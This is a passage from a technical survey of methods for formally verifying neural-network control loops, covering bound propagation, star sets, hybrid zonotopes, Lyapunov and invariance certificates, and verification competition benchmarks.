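Li and colleagues substitute the controller into the plant, as in the step network, and pass the result to the verifier as one graph. Their smallest example is a learned model of the whole closed loop,

x + 0.1·N(x)

where N is a network with two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs and x starts in [−1, 1]. The program consists of the network, one line that adds its output to the state, and the limits on x. The verifier returns a lower and an upper bound on the next state. By default it goes on refining them for up to six minutes, but the user can ask for a single iteration, which returns the plain CROWN bound almost at once.

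To check a property such as a Lyapunov condition instead, the user adds it to the graph. Changing the property usually means editing a few lines of code.

To cover several time steps, the tutorial bounds the next state with a box and uses that box as the input for the following step. Each new box discards the relations between state variables that the linear bounds had kept, so this method is not equivalent to bounding the unrolled network described earlier. The tutorial does put several steps into one graph for a planning problem, where the inputs are the actions over H steps and the output is their total cost.

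### Training a controller against its own bounds

A verifier normally receives a finished controller, but differentiable bounds let training take the verifier's limitations into account. Suppose the controller in the running example had a gain of 0.3 instead of 0.5, so that u = −0.3x. The next state could then reach 0.7, above the limit of 0.6. For gains g near 0.3, the upper bound with adjusted slopes is 1 − g, so its derivative with respect to g is −1. Gradient descent on the bound therefore raises the gain, and the proof succeeds once g reaches 0.4.

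With all lower slopes fixed at 0, the upper bound is 1.0 for every gain between 0 and 2. Its derivative with respect to the gain is therefore zero, and training would have no information about how to improve the controller.

Li and colleagues describe a general form of this method called certified training. It divides the state space into boxes and penalizes each box on which the verifier's bound violates the condition. If training cannot remove the violation in a box, the method splits the box and continues with the halves. They report that, on a planar quadrotor, this produced a model that took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples alone.

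Wu and colleagues applied the idea to unrolled networks. They start from a controller trained by ordinary safe reinforcement learning, which rewards progress and penalizes unsafe behavior but doesn't prove safety. They then divide the initial set into cells and train in phases. In phase 1 they try to prove safety after one step, in phase 2 after two steps, and so on up to K steps. With this ordering, known as curriculum learning, each phase begins with a controller that already behaves predictably over the earlier steps.

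In phase k the verifier bounds the state after k steps from each cell. Where the bounds touch an unsafe region, the training loss includes a penalty. For an obstacle that occupies the interval from s to t and bounds that run from lo to hi, the penalty can be

max(hi − s, 0) · max(t − lo, 0)

This penalty is zero if the bounds miss the obstacle and positive if they overlap it. The complete loss adds a weighted penalty of this kind to the usual reinforcement learning loss, so the controller is still trained to make progress towards its goal.

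Training for step 20 could make step 10 unsafe again. Wu and colleagues therefore store cells that came close to an unsafe region in earlier phases and keep penalizing them. To limit memory use, they also cut the horizon into segments and restart each segment from a box.

Some cells usually remain unproved after the last phase. The method groups cells with similar violations, such as possible collisions with the same obstacle, and fine-tunes a copy of the controller for each group. It repeats this until every cell has a controller with a proof. At run time, the initial state determines which controller the system uses. Finding several controllers this way is easier than finding one for the whole initial set. A single controller covered about 97 per cent of the set for the planar quadrotor and 75 per cent for the three-dimensional one.

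### Verified horizons

Wu and colleagues compared their controllers with those from five safe reinforcement learning methods. The table gives the longest horizon over which the verifier proved safety for the entire initial set. The vehicle task and one of the planar quadrotor tasks have moving obstacles.

| Task | State variables | ReLUs in the dynamics network | Verified steps | Best baseline | Controllers used |
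|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 8 + 8 | 80 | 8 | 1 |
| Vehicle avoidance | 4 | 10 + 10 | 50 | 13 | 2 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 6 + 6 | 50 | 14 | 4 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 6 + 6 | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 12 | 16 + 16 | 15 | 4 | more than 1 |

The difference is mainly evidence for the training method. The baseline controllers were not trained to be verifiable, so their much shorter horizons better indicate what the verifier can do with an existing controller. On the planar quadrotor with moving obstacles, all five baselines were safe from more than 99 per cent of sampled initial states over 50 steps, but for four of them the verifier could not prove 50-step safety for any part of the initial set. Because so few samples were unsafe, loose bounds are a likelier explanation than unsafe controllers.

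Requiring a proof for the entire initial set also makes some differences look larger than they are. In lane following, the verifier proved 80 steps for 99.8 per cent of the set under one baseline, but only seven steps for the whole set. With the new controller, it proved all 80 steps for the whole set, but this came with a much lower average reward, 214 against 383 for the best baseline. The new controller earned the highest reward on the vehicle task and came close to the best on the planar quadrotor. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, it earned 122 against 145.

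The dynamics networks have only 12 to 32 hidden ReLUs. The quadrotor models use time steps of 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps cover one second of flight and 15 steps cover 0.3 seconds. Wu and colleagues also sampled ten million initial states and found no violation over 500 steps, but this does not prove that none can occur beyond the verified horizon. They acknowledge that a finite-horizon guarantee is weaker than one from an invariant set, but argue that it is easier to achieve for systems like these.

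### Planning with bounds that are no longer sound

*BaB-ND* uses the same method to choose actions, which Wei and Liu did with a MILP solver. Its planner searches for a whole sequence of actions that minimizes a total cost, such as the distance between an object and its target. The dynamics network, copied H times, maps the action sequence to predicted states.

The search divides the space of action sequences into boxes. The planner samples plans within a box to compute their costs, and uses bound propagation to estimate the lowest cost of any plan in the box. If this estimate is higher than the best cost found so far, the planner discards the box. If the bounds were sound, the planner would never discard the best plan, and the best cost could improve by at most the gap between it and the lowest bound among the remaining boxes. The tutorial's planning example works this way.

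Shen and colleagues gave up that guarantee because they found plain CROWN too loose and too slow over long horizons. They stop the backward substitution at an intermediate layer instead of continuing to the actions, and they take the range of each intermediate value from the sampled plans. A sampled range can miss extreme values, so the resulting bound may be wrong and the planner may discard a box that contains the best plan. They accept this because a planner needs a good plan, not a proof that no better one exists, but a safety proof could not use these bounds.

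The change allows much larger models. Shen and colleagues compared their planner, *BaB-ND*, with a mixed-integer solver on 36 combinations of model size and horizon, for a robot that pushes a T-shaped object. Within five minutes, the solver found the optimal plan in 6 cases, a worse plan in 3, and no plan in 27. *BaB-ND* handled horizons of 20 steps with a dynamics network of more than 500,000 parameters. However, the solver was also trying to prove its answer optimal, so the two methods were not doing the same task.

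In a harder version of the task, with obstacles, *BaB-ND* reached a final cost of 0.23, compared with 1.04 for the best method that only samples or follows gradients. The bounds account for a modest part of the planner's performance, and the rest comes from the sampling and the rules for choosing and cutting boxes. When Shen and colleagues replaced every lower bound with zero, the total cost rose by about 1 per cent on the pushing task and 8 per cent on an object-sorting task.

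Huan Zhang, the first author of the CROWN paper, also co-wrote the tutorial, the training paper by Wu and colleagues, and *BaB-ND*, so none of these is an independent test of the method. Their accounts of its main weakness agree. Wu and colleagues report that, for a fixed amount of splitting, the bounds loosen as the unrolled network gets deeper. They responded by training the controller to keep the bounds tight, while Shen and colleagues gave up soundness.

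## Carrying sets forward one step at a time

Set propagation avoids the deep unrolled network, where linear bounds become loose. It starts with the set of initial states, computes the set of states one step later, and sends that set through the same step network again. After K steps, this gives a reachable set for every step from 1 to K, which the user can plot or check against a second obstacle without another run. A MILP, by contrast, gives the extreme value of one expression at a time, and CROWN needs a new backward pass for each new expression.

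How well this works depends on the shape used to describe the set. With boxes, set propagation is the same interval arithmetic that failed in the running example. A richer shape can represent which action belongs to which state without unrolling many steps.

### Star sets

A star set contains every point

x = c + λ₁v₁ + … + λₘvₘ, where Pλ ≤ d.

Here c is the center, the vectors v are the basis vectors, and the inequalities Pλ ≤ d restrict the coefficients λ. An affine layer Wx + b maps the center to Wc + b and each basis vector v to Wv. The coefficients and their constraints stay the same, so the result is exact. This step is much slower with polyhedra described by their faces or corners, which is why Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) prefer star sets in *NNV*.

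A stable ReLU also keeps the star exact, because it either leaves its input unchanged or sets it to zero. An unstable ReLU splits the star in two. One half gets the constraint z ≥ 0 and keeps the neuron's value, and the other gets z ≤ 0 and sets the value to zero. Since z is a linear function of λ, each constraint adds one row to P.

The action is also a linear function of λ, so the state and the action can share coefficients. The pair (x, u) is then a single star with longer vectors, and choosing λ fixes both. In the running example, the initial star is x = λ with −1 ≤ λ ≤ 1. Splitting ReLU(x) gives two cases:

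- For λ ≥ 0, ReLU(−x) is zero and the pair (x, u) is λ·(1, −0.5). The dynamics network receives x + u = 0.5λ, which is never negative, so neither of its ReLUs needs a split. The next state is 0.5λ, which runs from 0 to 0.5.
- For λ ≤ 0, the pair has the same form, but x + u is never positive. The next state is 0.25λ, which runs from −0.25 to 0.

The false pair x = 1, u = 0.5 cannot occur, because λ = 1 gives u = −0.5. Two stars therefore describe the step exactly. Each star lies on one side of zero, so neither splits again, and two stars are enough for any number of steps.

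The approximate variant never splits a star. For each unstable ReLU, it adds a coefficient for the neuron's output, with the same three limits as in the relaxed MILP. These limits form a triangle on a graph of output against input. The running example needs one star with five coefficients, and the resulting range of [−0.25, 0.5] happens to be exact.

That result depends on how the skip connection is encoded. If a plain layered network carries x forward as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the approximate star relaxes those two neurons as well. The computed range of x + u then grows from [−0.5, 0.5] to [−0.75, 0.75], so the bound on the next state exceeds the 0.6 limit and the proof fails. The one-neuron form, ReLU(x + 1) − 1, avoids this growth because its neuron is stable and needs no relaxation. The exact variant gives the right answer with either form.

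### What NNV does in a closed loop

NNV, a MATLAB tool for verifying networks and control systems, offers both variants. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still describes NNV's star method as computing exact or over-approximate sets layer by layer, and notes that the method parallelizes naturally.

In a closed loop, NNV passes the state set through the controller and then through the plant. When the plant is linear, Tran and colleagues keep the state and action linked through shared coefficients. The exact mode keeps every star produced by the controller's splits, and the number of stars grows quickly over time. The approximate mode encloses all the stars in one box after each step, which leaves a single set but loses the relations between state variables.

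Tran and colleagues tested the approximate mode on a car following another car that suddenly brakes. The controller had five layers of 20 ReLUs, and the following car had to keep a safe distance for 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. With a linear plant, NNV proved safety when the lead car started at 27 m/s or faster and found violations at lower speeds. Each case took 9 to 20 seconds. They then added a small friction term, which made the plant nonlinear. Verification took 22.7 times as long on average, and every case was unsafe. They had trained the controller on the linear model, and they warn that the same mismatch can arise between a simulated plant and a real one.

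NNV has no plant class for neural networks. The manual page *Neural Network Control Systems* lists five plant classes: linear and nonlinear plants in continuous or discrete time, and hybrid automata, which switch between several modes. The additions in *NNV3* (2026), the latest version, include graph networks, video inputs and uncertain weights, but no new plant class. A user with a neural plant model therefore has two options.

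The first option is to enter the dynamics network as a nonlinear plant. The discrete-time class accepts any MATLAB function that returns the next state, so the user can write the network's matrix products and activations in one. An example in NNV's *Neural ODEs* does this in continuous time for a small network with sigmoid activations. NNV passes nonlinear plants to CORA, a toolbox that encloses smooth dynamics with Taylor expansions and zonotopes. A zonotope is a star whose only constraints are that each coefficient lies between −1 and 1.

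This option loses much of the advantage of a ReLU plant. NNV's exact analysis covers only linear plants, so the result is an over-approximation even though the step network is piecewise linear. A ReLU has no derivative at zero, so it is poorly suited to a Taylor expansion. A zonotope also cannot represent the general constraints of a star, so passing the set to the plant may lose some of the link between state and action. The slowdown of 22.7 came from a plant with one quadratic friction term per car, so it is weak evidence of how long a large network would take.

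The second option skips the plant classes. The user joins the controller and the dynamics network into one feedforward ReLU network, runs NNV's ordinary network analysis on it, and uses each output set as the input set for the next step. The manual does not list this as a way to enter a plant, but the star method supports it, and the exact mode remains available. The user has to build the skip connection and write the loop over time steps, and the number of stars can still grow at every step.

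### How many regions there are

Each star in the exact variant corresponds to an activation pattern, which is a list of the active ReLUs. A network with N ReLUs has 2ᴺ patterns, but most of them cannot occur for any input. In the running example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) cannot both be active. Only two of the 16 patterns hold on a region of positive length, one for positive x and one for negative x.

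*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) cites an empirical estimate of about Nⁿ patterns for a network with n inputs. The paper also reports region counts for a learned model of the van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two state variables. The table compares these counts with the estimate.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Conceivable patterns | Estimate Nⁿ | Regions found |
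|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Oscillator, 1 step | 2 | 40 | about 10¹² | 1,600 | 248 |
| Oscillator, 10 steps | 2 | 400 | about 10¹²⁰ | 160,000 | 33,946 |

The estimate is too high in each row, but it predicts the growth fairly well. Ten times as many ReLUs should give 100 times as many regions, and the actual factor was 137. For a fixed number of state variables, the count therefore seems to grow polynomially with the horizon. But the exponent is the number of state variables, so doubling the horizon for a quadrotor with 12 of them would multiply the regions by 4,096.

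These counts cover the whole domain, and a small initial set intersects fewer regions. The number of regions also depends on the weights. Tran and colleagues checked one safety property on 45 collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs. The exact method needed 88 stars for one network and 70,631 for another, and took from under two seconds to nearly seven minutes. The approximate method took less than three seconds on every network, but proved the property for only 29 of the 42 networks on which it holds. Vincent and Schwager note that no known method accurately predicts the number of regions without listing them.

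### Marching from one region to the next

Vincent and Schwager list the regions without going through the network layer by layer. Their algorithm evaluates the network at one state and records which ReLUs are active. With that pattern fixed, every ReLU input is an affine function of the state, so each neuron contributes one linear inequality, and together these inequalities define the region. The algorithm solves linear programs to remove the redundant inequalities, and each one left corresponds to a face of the region. It then crosses each face into the neighboring region and repeats the process until it finds no new regions.

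Crossing a face can change several neurons at once. In the running example, the region containing x = 0.3 has only one face inside the domain, at x = 0, where all four ReLUs change. Switching off ReLU(x) alone would give one of the 14 patterns that have no region of positive length. Vincent and Schwager prove a rule that identifies which neurons must change together.

This order of work lets the algorithm stop as soon as it finds an unsafe region. On two collision-avoidance networks that violate a property, it took 0.01 seconds, while a layer-by-layer exact method took between five and seven seconds. On two networks that satisfy the property, it had to visit every region and took about twice as long as the layer-by-layer method.

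Once the regions are known, the algorithm can analyze a learned model over an infinite horizon. Each region has its own affine map, so finding an equilibrium inside it means solving a small linear system. If the equilibrium is stable, the algorithm puts a small invariant polyhedron around it and works backward to find the states that reach the polyhedron in one step, two steps and so on. All of these states converge to the equilibrium. The search covers only equilibria in the interior of a region, so it would miss the one in the running example, which lies on the boundary at x = 0.

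In the largest test, Vincent and Schwager modeled a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway using camera images. They joined an image model, a controller and a learned dynamics model, all neural networks, into one ReLU network that represents the whole control loop. Its state has two variables, the distance from the centerline and the heading error. The network had 93,298 regions, which took 44 hours to list. The analysis found two stable equilibria, so the modeled aircraft can settle in two different states. It also traced back, through 51 steps, the states that lead to each equilibrium.

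For this backward search, they reused the regions of a single step instead of joining copies of the network. When the step network is continuously invertible, the states that lead into a connected set are themselves connected, so the algorithm only has to explore neighbors of regions it has already found. On the ten-step oscillator, this shortcut reduced the number of regions visited from 33,946 to 2,735 and the time from 16 minutes to one. They were surprised to find that several ordinarily trained networks were continuously invertible.

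### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope is a zonotope whose coefficients must satisfy linear equations, with some coefficients restricted to −1 or 1. Each setting of these binary coefficients selects one convex piece, so one hybrid zonotope can describe a union of many pieces without listing the regions.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, use this to describe the graph of a ReLU, meaning the set of all its input-output pairs. For an input between l and h, the pairs (z, y) are

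z = (l/2)(ξ₁ + δ) + (h/2)(1 − ξ₂)

y = (h/2)(1 − ξ₂)

with ξ₁ + ξ₃ + δ = 1 and ξ₂ + ξ₄ − δ = 1. Every ξ lies between −1 and 1, and δ is either −1 or 1. If δ = 1, the second equation forces ξ₂ = 1, so y = 0 and z runs from l to 0. If δ = −1, the first equation forces ξ₁ = 1, so y = z and both run from 0 to h. These are the two halves of the ReLU.

Connecting such graphs layer by layer gives the exact graph of the whole network. Each neuron adds four continuous coefficients, one binary coefficient and three equations, so the description grows linearly with the number of neurons. Zhang and Xu's earlier construction in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* grew exponentially in the worst case, but letting its binary coefficients vary continuously gave the convex hull of the reachable set, the tightest possible convex enclosure. In the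 linear-size construction, the same relaxation gives a separate triangle for each neuron, which is usually looser.

The compact description also defers the hard computation: checking whether a hybrid zonotope touches an unsafe region requires solving a MILP over its binary coefficients. After two steps of the running example, the hybrid zonotope has eight binary coefficients, with 256 possible settings, while the exact star method keeps two stars. Stars are therefore the better choice when few patterns are feasible, and hybrid zonotopes are better when there are too many to list.

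### Two recurrent networks in a loop

The hybrid zonotope papers above assume a linear plant. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, replace it with a neural network. Their plant and controller are both recurrent, so each layer also receives its own output from the previous time step. They stack the two into one recurrent network and compute the exact set of pairs (x₁, xₜ), where x₁ is the initial state and xₜ is the state at step t.

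Restricting x₁ in these pairs to the initial set gives the reachable states, and restricting xₜ to an unsafe region gives every initial state that leads there. In the running example, the pairs for one step with positive x are (x, 0.5x). If states above 0.4 were unsafe, this method would return all the unsafe initial states, which are those above 0.8, whereas a MILP solver would return one of them as a counterexample.

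Zhang and Xu say that their method needs no unrolling, and they do not build the unrolled network. But the set at step t still has a binary coefficient for every unstable ReLU up to that step, as an unrolled MILP would. They use CROWN bounds to identify the unstable neurons. With looser bounds, the result is still exact but may have more binary coefficients, as in a MILP.

To control the growth, the user limits the number of binary coefficients. The method scores each unstable ReLU by the area of its triangle, −lh/2, and ranks the neurons across all layers and time steps. Those with the largest areas keep their exact graphs, and the rest get triangles. In the running example, with exact input ranges for the first step, the controller's neurons each score 0.5 and those in the dynamics network each score 0.125, so a limit of two would keep the controller exact. Raising the limit can only shrink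 the computed set, which becomes exact once the limit covers every unstable neuron. Ranking by area is a heuristic because it ignores how strongly a neuron affects the final state.

The main example is a pair of carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables and two forces. The plant network has four memory units and the controller has eight. The number of unstable ReLUs was 3, 5, 6 and 9 at steps 2 to 5. A limit of nine binary coefficients gave the exact sets, and a limit of two gave larger sets that contained them. At step 5, the lower limit replaces seven binary coefficients with continuous ones, so the solver has fewer cases to try, but the number of equations stays at 27, not counting those that describe the initial set.

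The plant model in this example is also unusual because, as Zhang and Xu write it, the plant network receives only the action and carries the state in its memory, which starts at zero. The first predicted state therefore depends on the initial positions and velocities only through the controller's action. They say the method extends easily to a non-zero initial memory. They give no run times, and the example has only 12 memory units and five steps, so it shows that the method works but not how far it scales.

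## Certificates that need only one step

All the methods above need more computation or give looser bounds as the horizon grows, and a proof for K steps does not cover step K + 1. Invariance and Lyapunov proofs avoid both problems because they need only one copy of the step network and their conclusions hold for all time.

### Invariance

An invariance query tests whether G(x) lies in S for every x in S. For S = [−1, 1] in the running example, even the loosest CROWN calculation proves this, because its interval of [−0.5, 1.0] fits inside S, although it was too wide to prove the limit of 0.6. Since S is invariant, every state from step 1 onward is the image of a state in S, so the tighter upper bound of 0.5 holds at all of those steps.

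One can also describe S by a function h, called a barrier function, that is non-negative exactly on S. For S = [−1, 1], one such function is h(x) = 1 − |x|. The verifier must show that h(G(x)) ≥ 0 whenever h(x) ≥ 0.

### Why unrolling cannot settle every infinite horizon

Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1995 that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. Each neuron in these networks clips a weighted sum to the range from 0 to 1. Since clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), one update of such a network is a ReLU step network.

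The simulation stores a string of bits as a single number q in base 4, with the digit 1 for a zero bit and 3 for a one bit. The string "10" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To read the first bit, the network computes clip(4q − 2), which is 1 here. To delete it, the network computes 4q − 2·(first bit) − 1, which leaves 1/4, the code for "0". Two such numbers can hold the machine's tape, one for each side of the reading position.

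If a neuron switches to 1 when the simulated program halts, we can label the region of the state space where it equals 1 as unsafe. An algorithm that could always decide whether a loop ever enters an unsafe region would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Unrolling eventually finds any violation, because a violation happens at some finite step, but if the loop is safe, the user may add steps forever without getting an answer. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues proved undecidability for environments that can respond in several ways to one action, but this argument also applies to deterministic loops.

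The result rules out a method that works for every network, and it assumes exact arithmetic with unlimited digits. It doesn't prevent a proof for a particular loop, as the running example shows.

### Lyapunov decrease

Invariance does not guarantee that the state converges. To prove convergence, the verifier checks that V(G(x)) − V(x) is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. The graph for this query contains the controller and the dynamics network once each, but V twice, because V is evaluated at both the current and the next state.

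With V(x) = |x| in the running example, V(G(x)) − V(x) is −0.5x for positive x and −0.75|x| for negative x. Both cases give |G(x)| ≤ 0.5|x|, so after k steps the state is within 0.5ᵏ of zero. Seven steps are enough to bring it within 0.01 of zero.

The joined graph computes V(G(x)) and V(x) from the same x, and with a cut at x = 0 the bounds are again exact. Bounding the two values separately does not work, because the separate bounds, V(G(x)) at most 0.5 and V(x) at least 0, only show that their difference is at most 0.5.

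The difference is zero at the equilibrium, so a strict inequality fails there and a small rounding error can make the proof fail nearby. In their example code, Li and colleagues accept any value below 10⁻⁶. Leaving out a small neighborhood of the equilibrium is stricter, but the proof then shows only that the state reaches this neighborhood. In discrete time the state could jump out again, so the user needs a separate invariance proof to show that it stays.

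### Three networks in one integer program

Dai and colleagues applied this idea to a loop in which the controller, the plant and the Lyapunov function are all networks. They chose formulas that satisfy some of the conditions automatically. For example, they subtract the dynamics network's output at the equilibrium and add the equilibrium state, so the model stays exactly at rest there. Their Lyapunov function is

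V(x) = N(x) − N(x\*) + |R(x − x\*)|₁

where N is a leaky ReLU network, R is a matrix with full column rank, and |·|₁ is the sum of absolute values. The subtraction makes V zero at x\*. The last term is there because x\* probably lies inside one linear piece of N. On that piece N is a sloping plane, so N(x) − N(x\*) is negative on one side of x\*. A large enough R outweighs the slope. With N = 0 and R = 1 the formula gives |x|, the function used in the running example.

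Two MILPs then check a candidate over a box B around the equilibrium. One maximizes the violation of the condition that V is positive, and the other maximizes V(G(x)) − V(x) + εV(x). If both maxima are zero, the conditions hold throughout B. If not, the solver returns the state with the largest violation, which helps improve the controller and V.

Dai and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. One adds the counterexamples to a training set and trains on it. The other treats the worst violation as a function of the network weights and reduces it directly by gradient descent. The table gives the neurons in each hidden layer and the average time for the whole cycle of training and verification, on relatively small boxes.

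| System | States | Dynamics network | Controller | Lyapunov network | Training on counterexamples | Reducing the worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 + 5 | 2 + 2 | 8 + 4 + 4 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 7 + 7 | 6 + 4 | 10 + 10 + 4 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 12 | 10 + 10 | 16 + 8 | 16 + 12 + 8 | stopped after 5 days | 65.7 h |

The averages leave out two runs on the planar quadrotor that hit a six-hour limit, and those for the largest system come from only three runs. Larger boxes took longer, up to three hours for the pendulum and a day for the planar quadrotor. The networks are tiny by machine-learning standards. The decrease query for the three-dimensional quadrotor has at most 116 leaky ReLUs, counting those in V twice, plus the terms for the absolute values and the actuator limits.

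The small dynamics network also limited how well the proof applied to the original equations of motion. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, the network's mean squared error was about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times that of the other models, and a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. When Dai and colleagues simulated the original equations, V sometimes increased along a trajectory, although the quadrotor still reached its hovering position. The planar quadrotor did better in simulation. From 10,000 initial states in a box slightly larger than the verified one, the neural controller reached the goal 9,996 times, compared with 8,078 for a standard linear controller.

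A proof can allow for model error if the error has a known bound. Li and colleagues give a version of the Lyapunov condition with a disturbance w. Suppose the real next state in the running example is G(x) + w, with |w| at most 0.1. Then the new |x| is at most 0.5|x| + 0.1, so the state stays in [−1, 1] and settles to within 0.2 of zero. A mean squared error does not provide such a bound, because it is an average over samples and individual errors may be much larger.

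SMT solvers can also check Lyapunov conditions. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) uses dReal, a solver for nonlinear real arithmetic, on systems with two state variables. The learned dynamics networks have one hidden layer of 100 to 200 neurons, and the Lyapunov network has only six hidden neurons.

### Checking only where the certificate applies

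After checking the whole box B, Dai and colleagues look for the largest set of the form V(x) ≤ ρ inside it. They report this smaller set as the region from which the loop converges, because a trajectory that starts elsewhere in B may leave B. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, identify two faults in this procedure. It requires V to decrease even in parts of B outside the reported set. It also doesn't guarantee that the set is invariant, because in discrete time a state can jump across the edge of B to a point where V is small. Several people worked on both papers, so this is largely a correction of their own method.

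Their replacement defines S as the states in B with V(x) < ρ. For every x in B, at least one of these statements must hold:

- V(G(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and G(x) is in B.
- V(x) ≥ ρ.

Here κ is a fixed rate of decrease between 0 and 1. If x is in S, the second statement is false, so the first must be true. The next state is then in B and has V below ρ, so it is also in S. Outside S, a lower bound on V is enough, so the verifier can ignore the dynamics.

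The new S is also larger because it may touch the edges of B. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a loop with two state variables shrinks every state by 10 per cent per step, V(x) = x₁² + x₂², and B is the square [−1, 1]². The old procedure certifies the largest disc inside the square, which is 79 per cent of its area, while the new one certifies the whole square.

They check the condition with α,β-CROWN, which they adjusted to favor cuts at the equilibrium when it splits B. They compared it with mixed-integer programming on models that other researchers had trained and verified with that method. α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds rather than 448 for a pole balanced on a cart, and 217 seconds rather than 1,935 for a planar aircraft. An error in the earlier code left out part of the aircraft's region, and the comparison leaves out the same part. On a pendulum, α,β-CROWN was slightly slower because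 starting the program took most of the time.

These plants are modeled with equations rather than networks, so the timings are only indirect evidence for the loops considered here. Yang and colleagues' own planar quadrotor took 1.1 hours to verify, and a version with only lidar sensing took 8.9 hours. The lidar version adds a network to estimate the state, and the estimator contains its own copy of the plant model, so with a learned plant the graph for one step would contain the dynamics network twice.

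### Benchmarks with a learned plant

The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, has included Lyapunov problems since 2024. The first version, described in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), puts a neural controller, a quadratic Lyapunov function and the equations of a planar quadrotor into one file. A competing tool needs no special support for control, because it receives a graph and a range of inputs, as it would for an image classifier.

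*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the next year's version, LSNC-ReLU, in which a shallow ReLU network trained to approximate the quadrotor's dynamics replaces the equations. ReLU is then the only nonlinearity. Each problem requires a proof on a randomly chosen ring, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, which excludes the troublesome neighborhood of the equilibrium.

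*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists 80 problems for the benchmark, all on one network with six inputs and only 275 parameters. The time limits total 0.6 hours, or about 27 seconds per problem. Another benchmark, cersyve, contains neural certificates for control systems. Its networks have two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. They use ReLUs and skip connections, so any plant model inside them must be piecewise linear.

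LSNC-ReLU is a useful common test, but it favors verifiers that use linear bounds. The α,β-CROWN team proposed it and trained its controller and Lyapunov function with the method from *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), which makes networks easier to verify with such bounds. Two set-based tools, nnenum and CORA, did not enter this benchmark in 2026.

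Until recently, users of the competition's file format also had to merge the networks themselves. The old format could not express a property that applies the same network more than once, as a Lyapunov condition does with V. The version released in 2026 allows several networks in one specification, so a user could declare the controller, the plant and V separately and state how they connect.

### Invariant sets without a fixed controller

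An invariant set can also be computed from the dynamics network alone. A set is control invariant if every state in it has some permitted action that keeps the next state inside. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) compute such sets for ReLU dynamics networks in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*. Their algorithm divides the safe region into boxes and keeps those from which an action can return the state to the current set. It repeats this with the smaller set until the set stops shrinking. The individual checks use interval bounds and MILPs.

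The algorithm always stops because there are only finitely many boxes to remove. For example, a plant has next state 2x + u, with the action u in [−0.5, 0.5] and the safe region [−1, 1]. The largest control invariant set is [−0.5, 0.5], since beyond it even the strongest action cannot stop the state from moving further from zero. Without boxes, the set shrinks to a half-width of 0.75, then 0.625, then 0.5625, and never reaches 0.5. With boxes of width 0.125, the third round removes the whole box between 0.5 and 0.625, and the next round changes nothing.

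The resulting set can constrain a controller that plans its actions at run time, as the 2025 paper demonstrates on simulated lane keeping. A neural controller would still need its own invariance proof, because the set guarantees only that a suitable action exists. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A coarse grid may also yield a small or even empty set when a finer grid would yield a larger one.

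### The certificate has to be found

The main objection to one-step proofs is that somebody must first find a suitable S or V, and a failed attempt proves nothing about the loop. In the running example, if the user proposes S = [0.2, 1], the verifier returns the counterexample x = 0.2, whose next state is 0.1, outside S. The loop is still stable, but the user chose a bad set. A counterexample to a one-step condition may start from a state that the loop never reaches. A counterexample from an unrolled network is more informative because it is a trajectory of the model from a permitted initial state to an unsafe one.

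Yang and colleagues ran into this problem with the planar quadrotor. When they required V to decrease over the whole box, a gradient search kept finding violations during training, and no proof was possible. When they required the decrease only within S, training succeeded and the verifier completed the proof. The earlier failures were due to the stricter condition and did not show that the quadrotor could not be stabilized.

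In most of these successes, training could change the controller as well as the certificate. Finding a certificate for an already trained controller can be harder, since only S or V can then be adjusted. The method also does not work for some plants. Dai and colleagues give the example of the unicycle, which no controller of the well-behaved kind they use can stabilize.

Some safe loops cannot be certified by any invariant set that a ReLU network with rational weights can describe, however large the network. If every safe loop had such a set, one computer could list all these networks and check each with an exact solver, while a second unrolled the loop in search of a violation. One of the two would always finish, so together they would decide whether any given loop is safe, which is undecidable by Siegelmann and Sontag's result.

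## Unrolling the horizon or cutting it into steps

If nobody can find a certificate, the user can still try to prove safety for a fixed number of steps K. The user can give the verifier the unrolled network and check step K directly, or bound the state after one step, usually with a box, and use that box as the initial set for the next step. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, call these approaches one-shot and recursive analysis. Other papers call them symbolic and concrete. One-shot analysis usually gives tighter bounds and recursive analysis takes less computation, so people disagree about where, if anywhere, to cut the horizon.

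### What a restart loses

The main difference between the two approaches appears only with two or more state variables, where a box can include states the system cannot reach. The running example has one state variable, so its reachable set is always an interval, which a one-dimensional box represents exactly. A verifier that bounds each step exactly can therefore restart from [−0.25, 0.5] and still get the exact range after two steps.

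Consider a loop that rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step:

x₁′ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

x₂′ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

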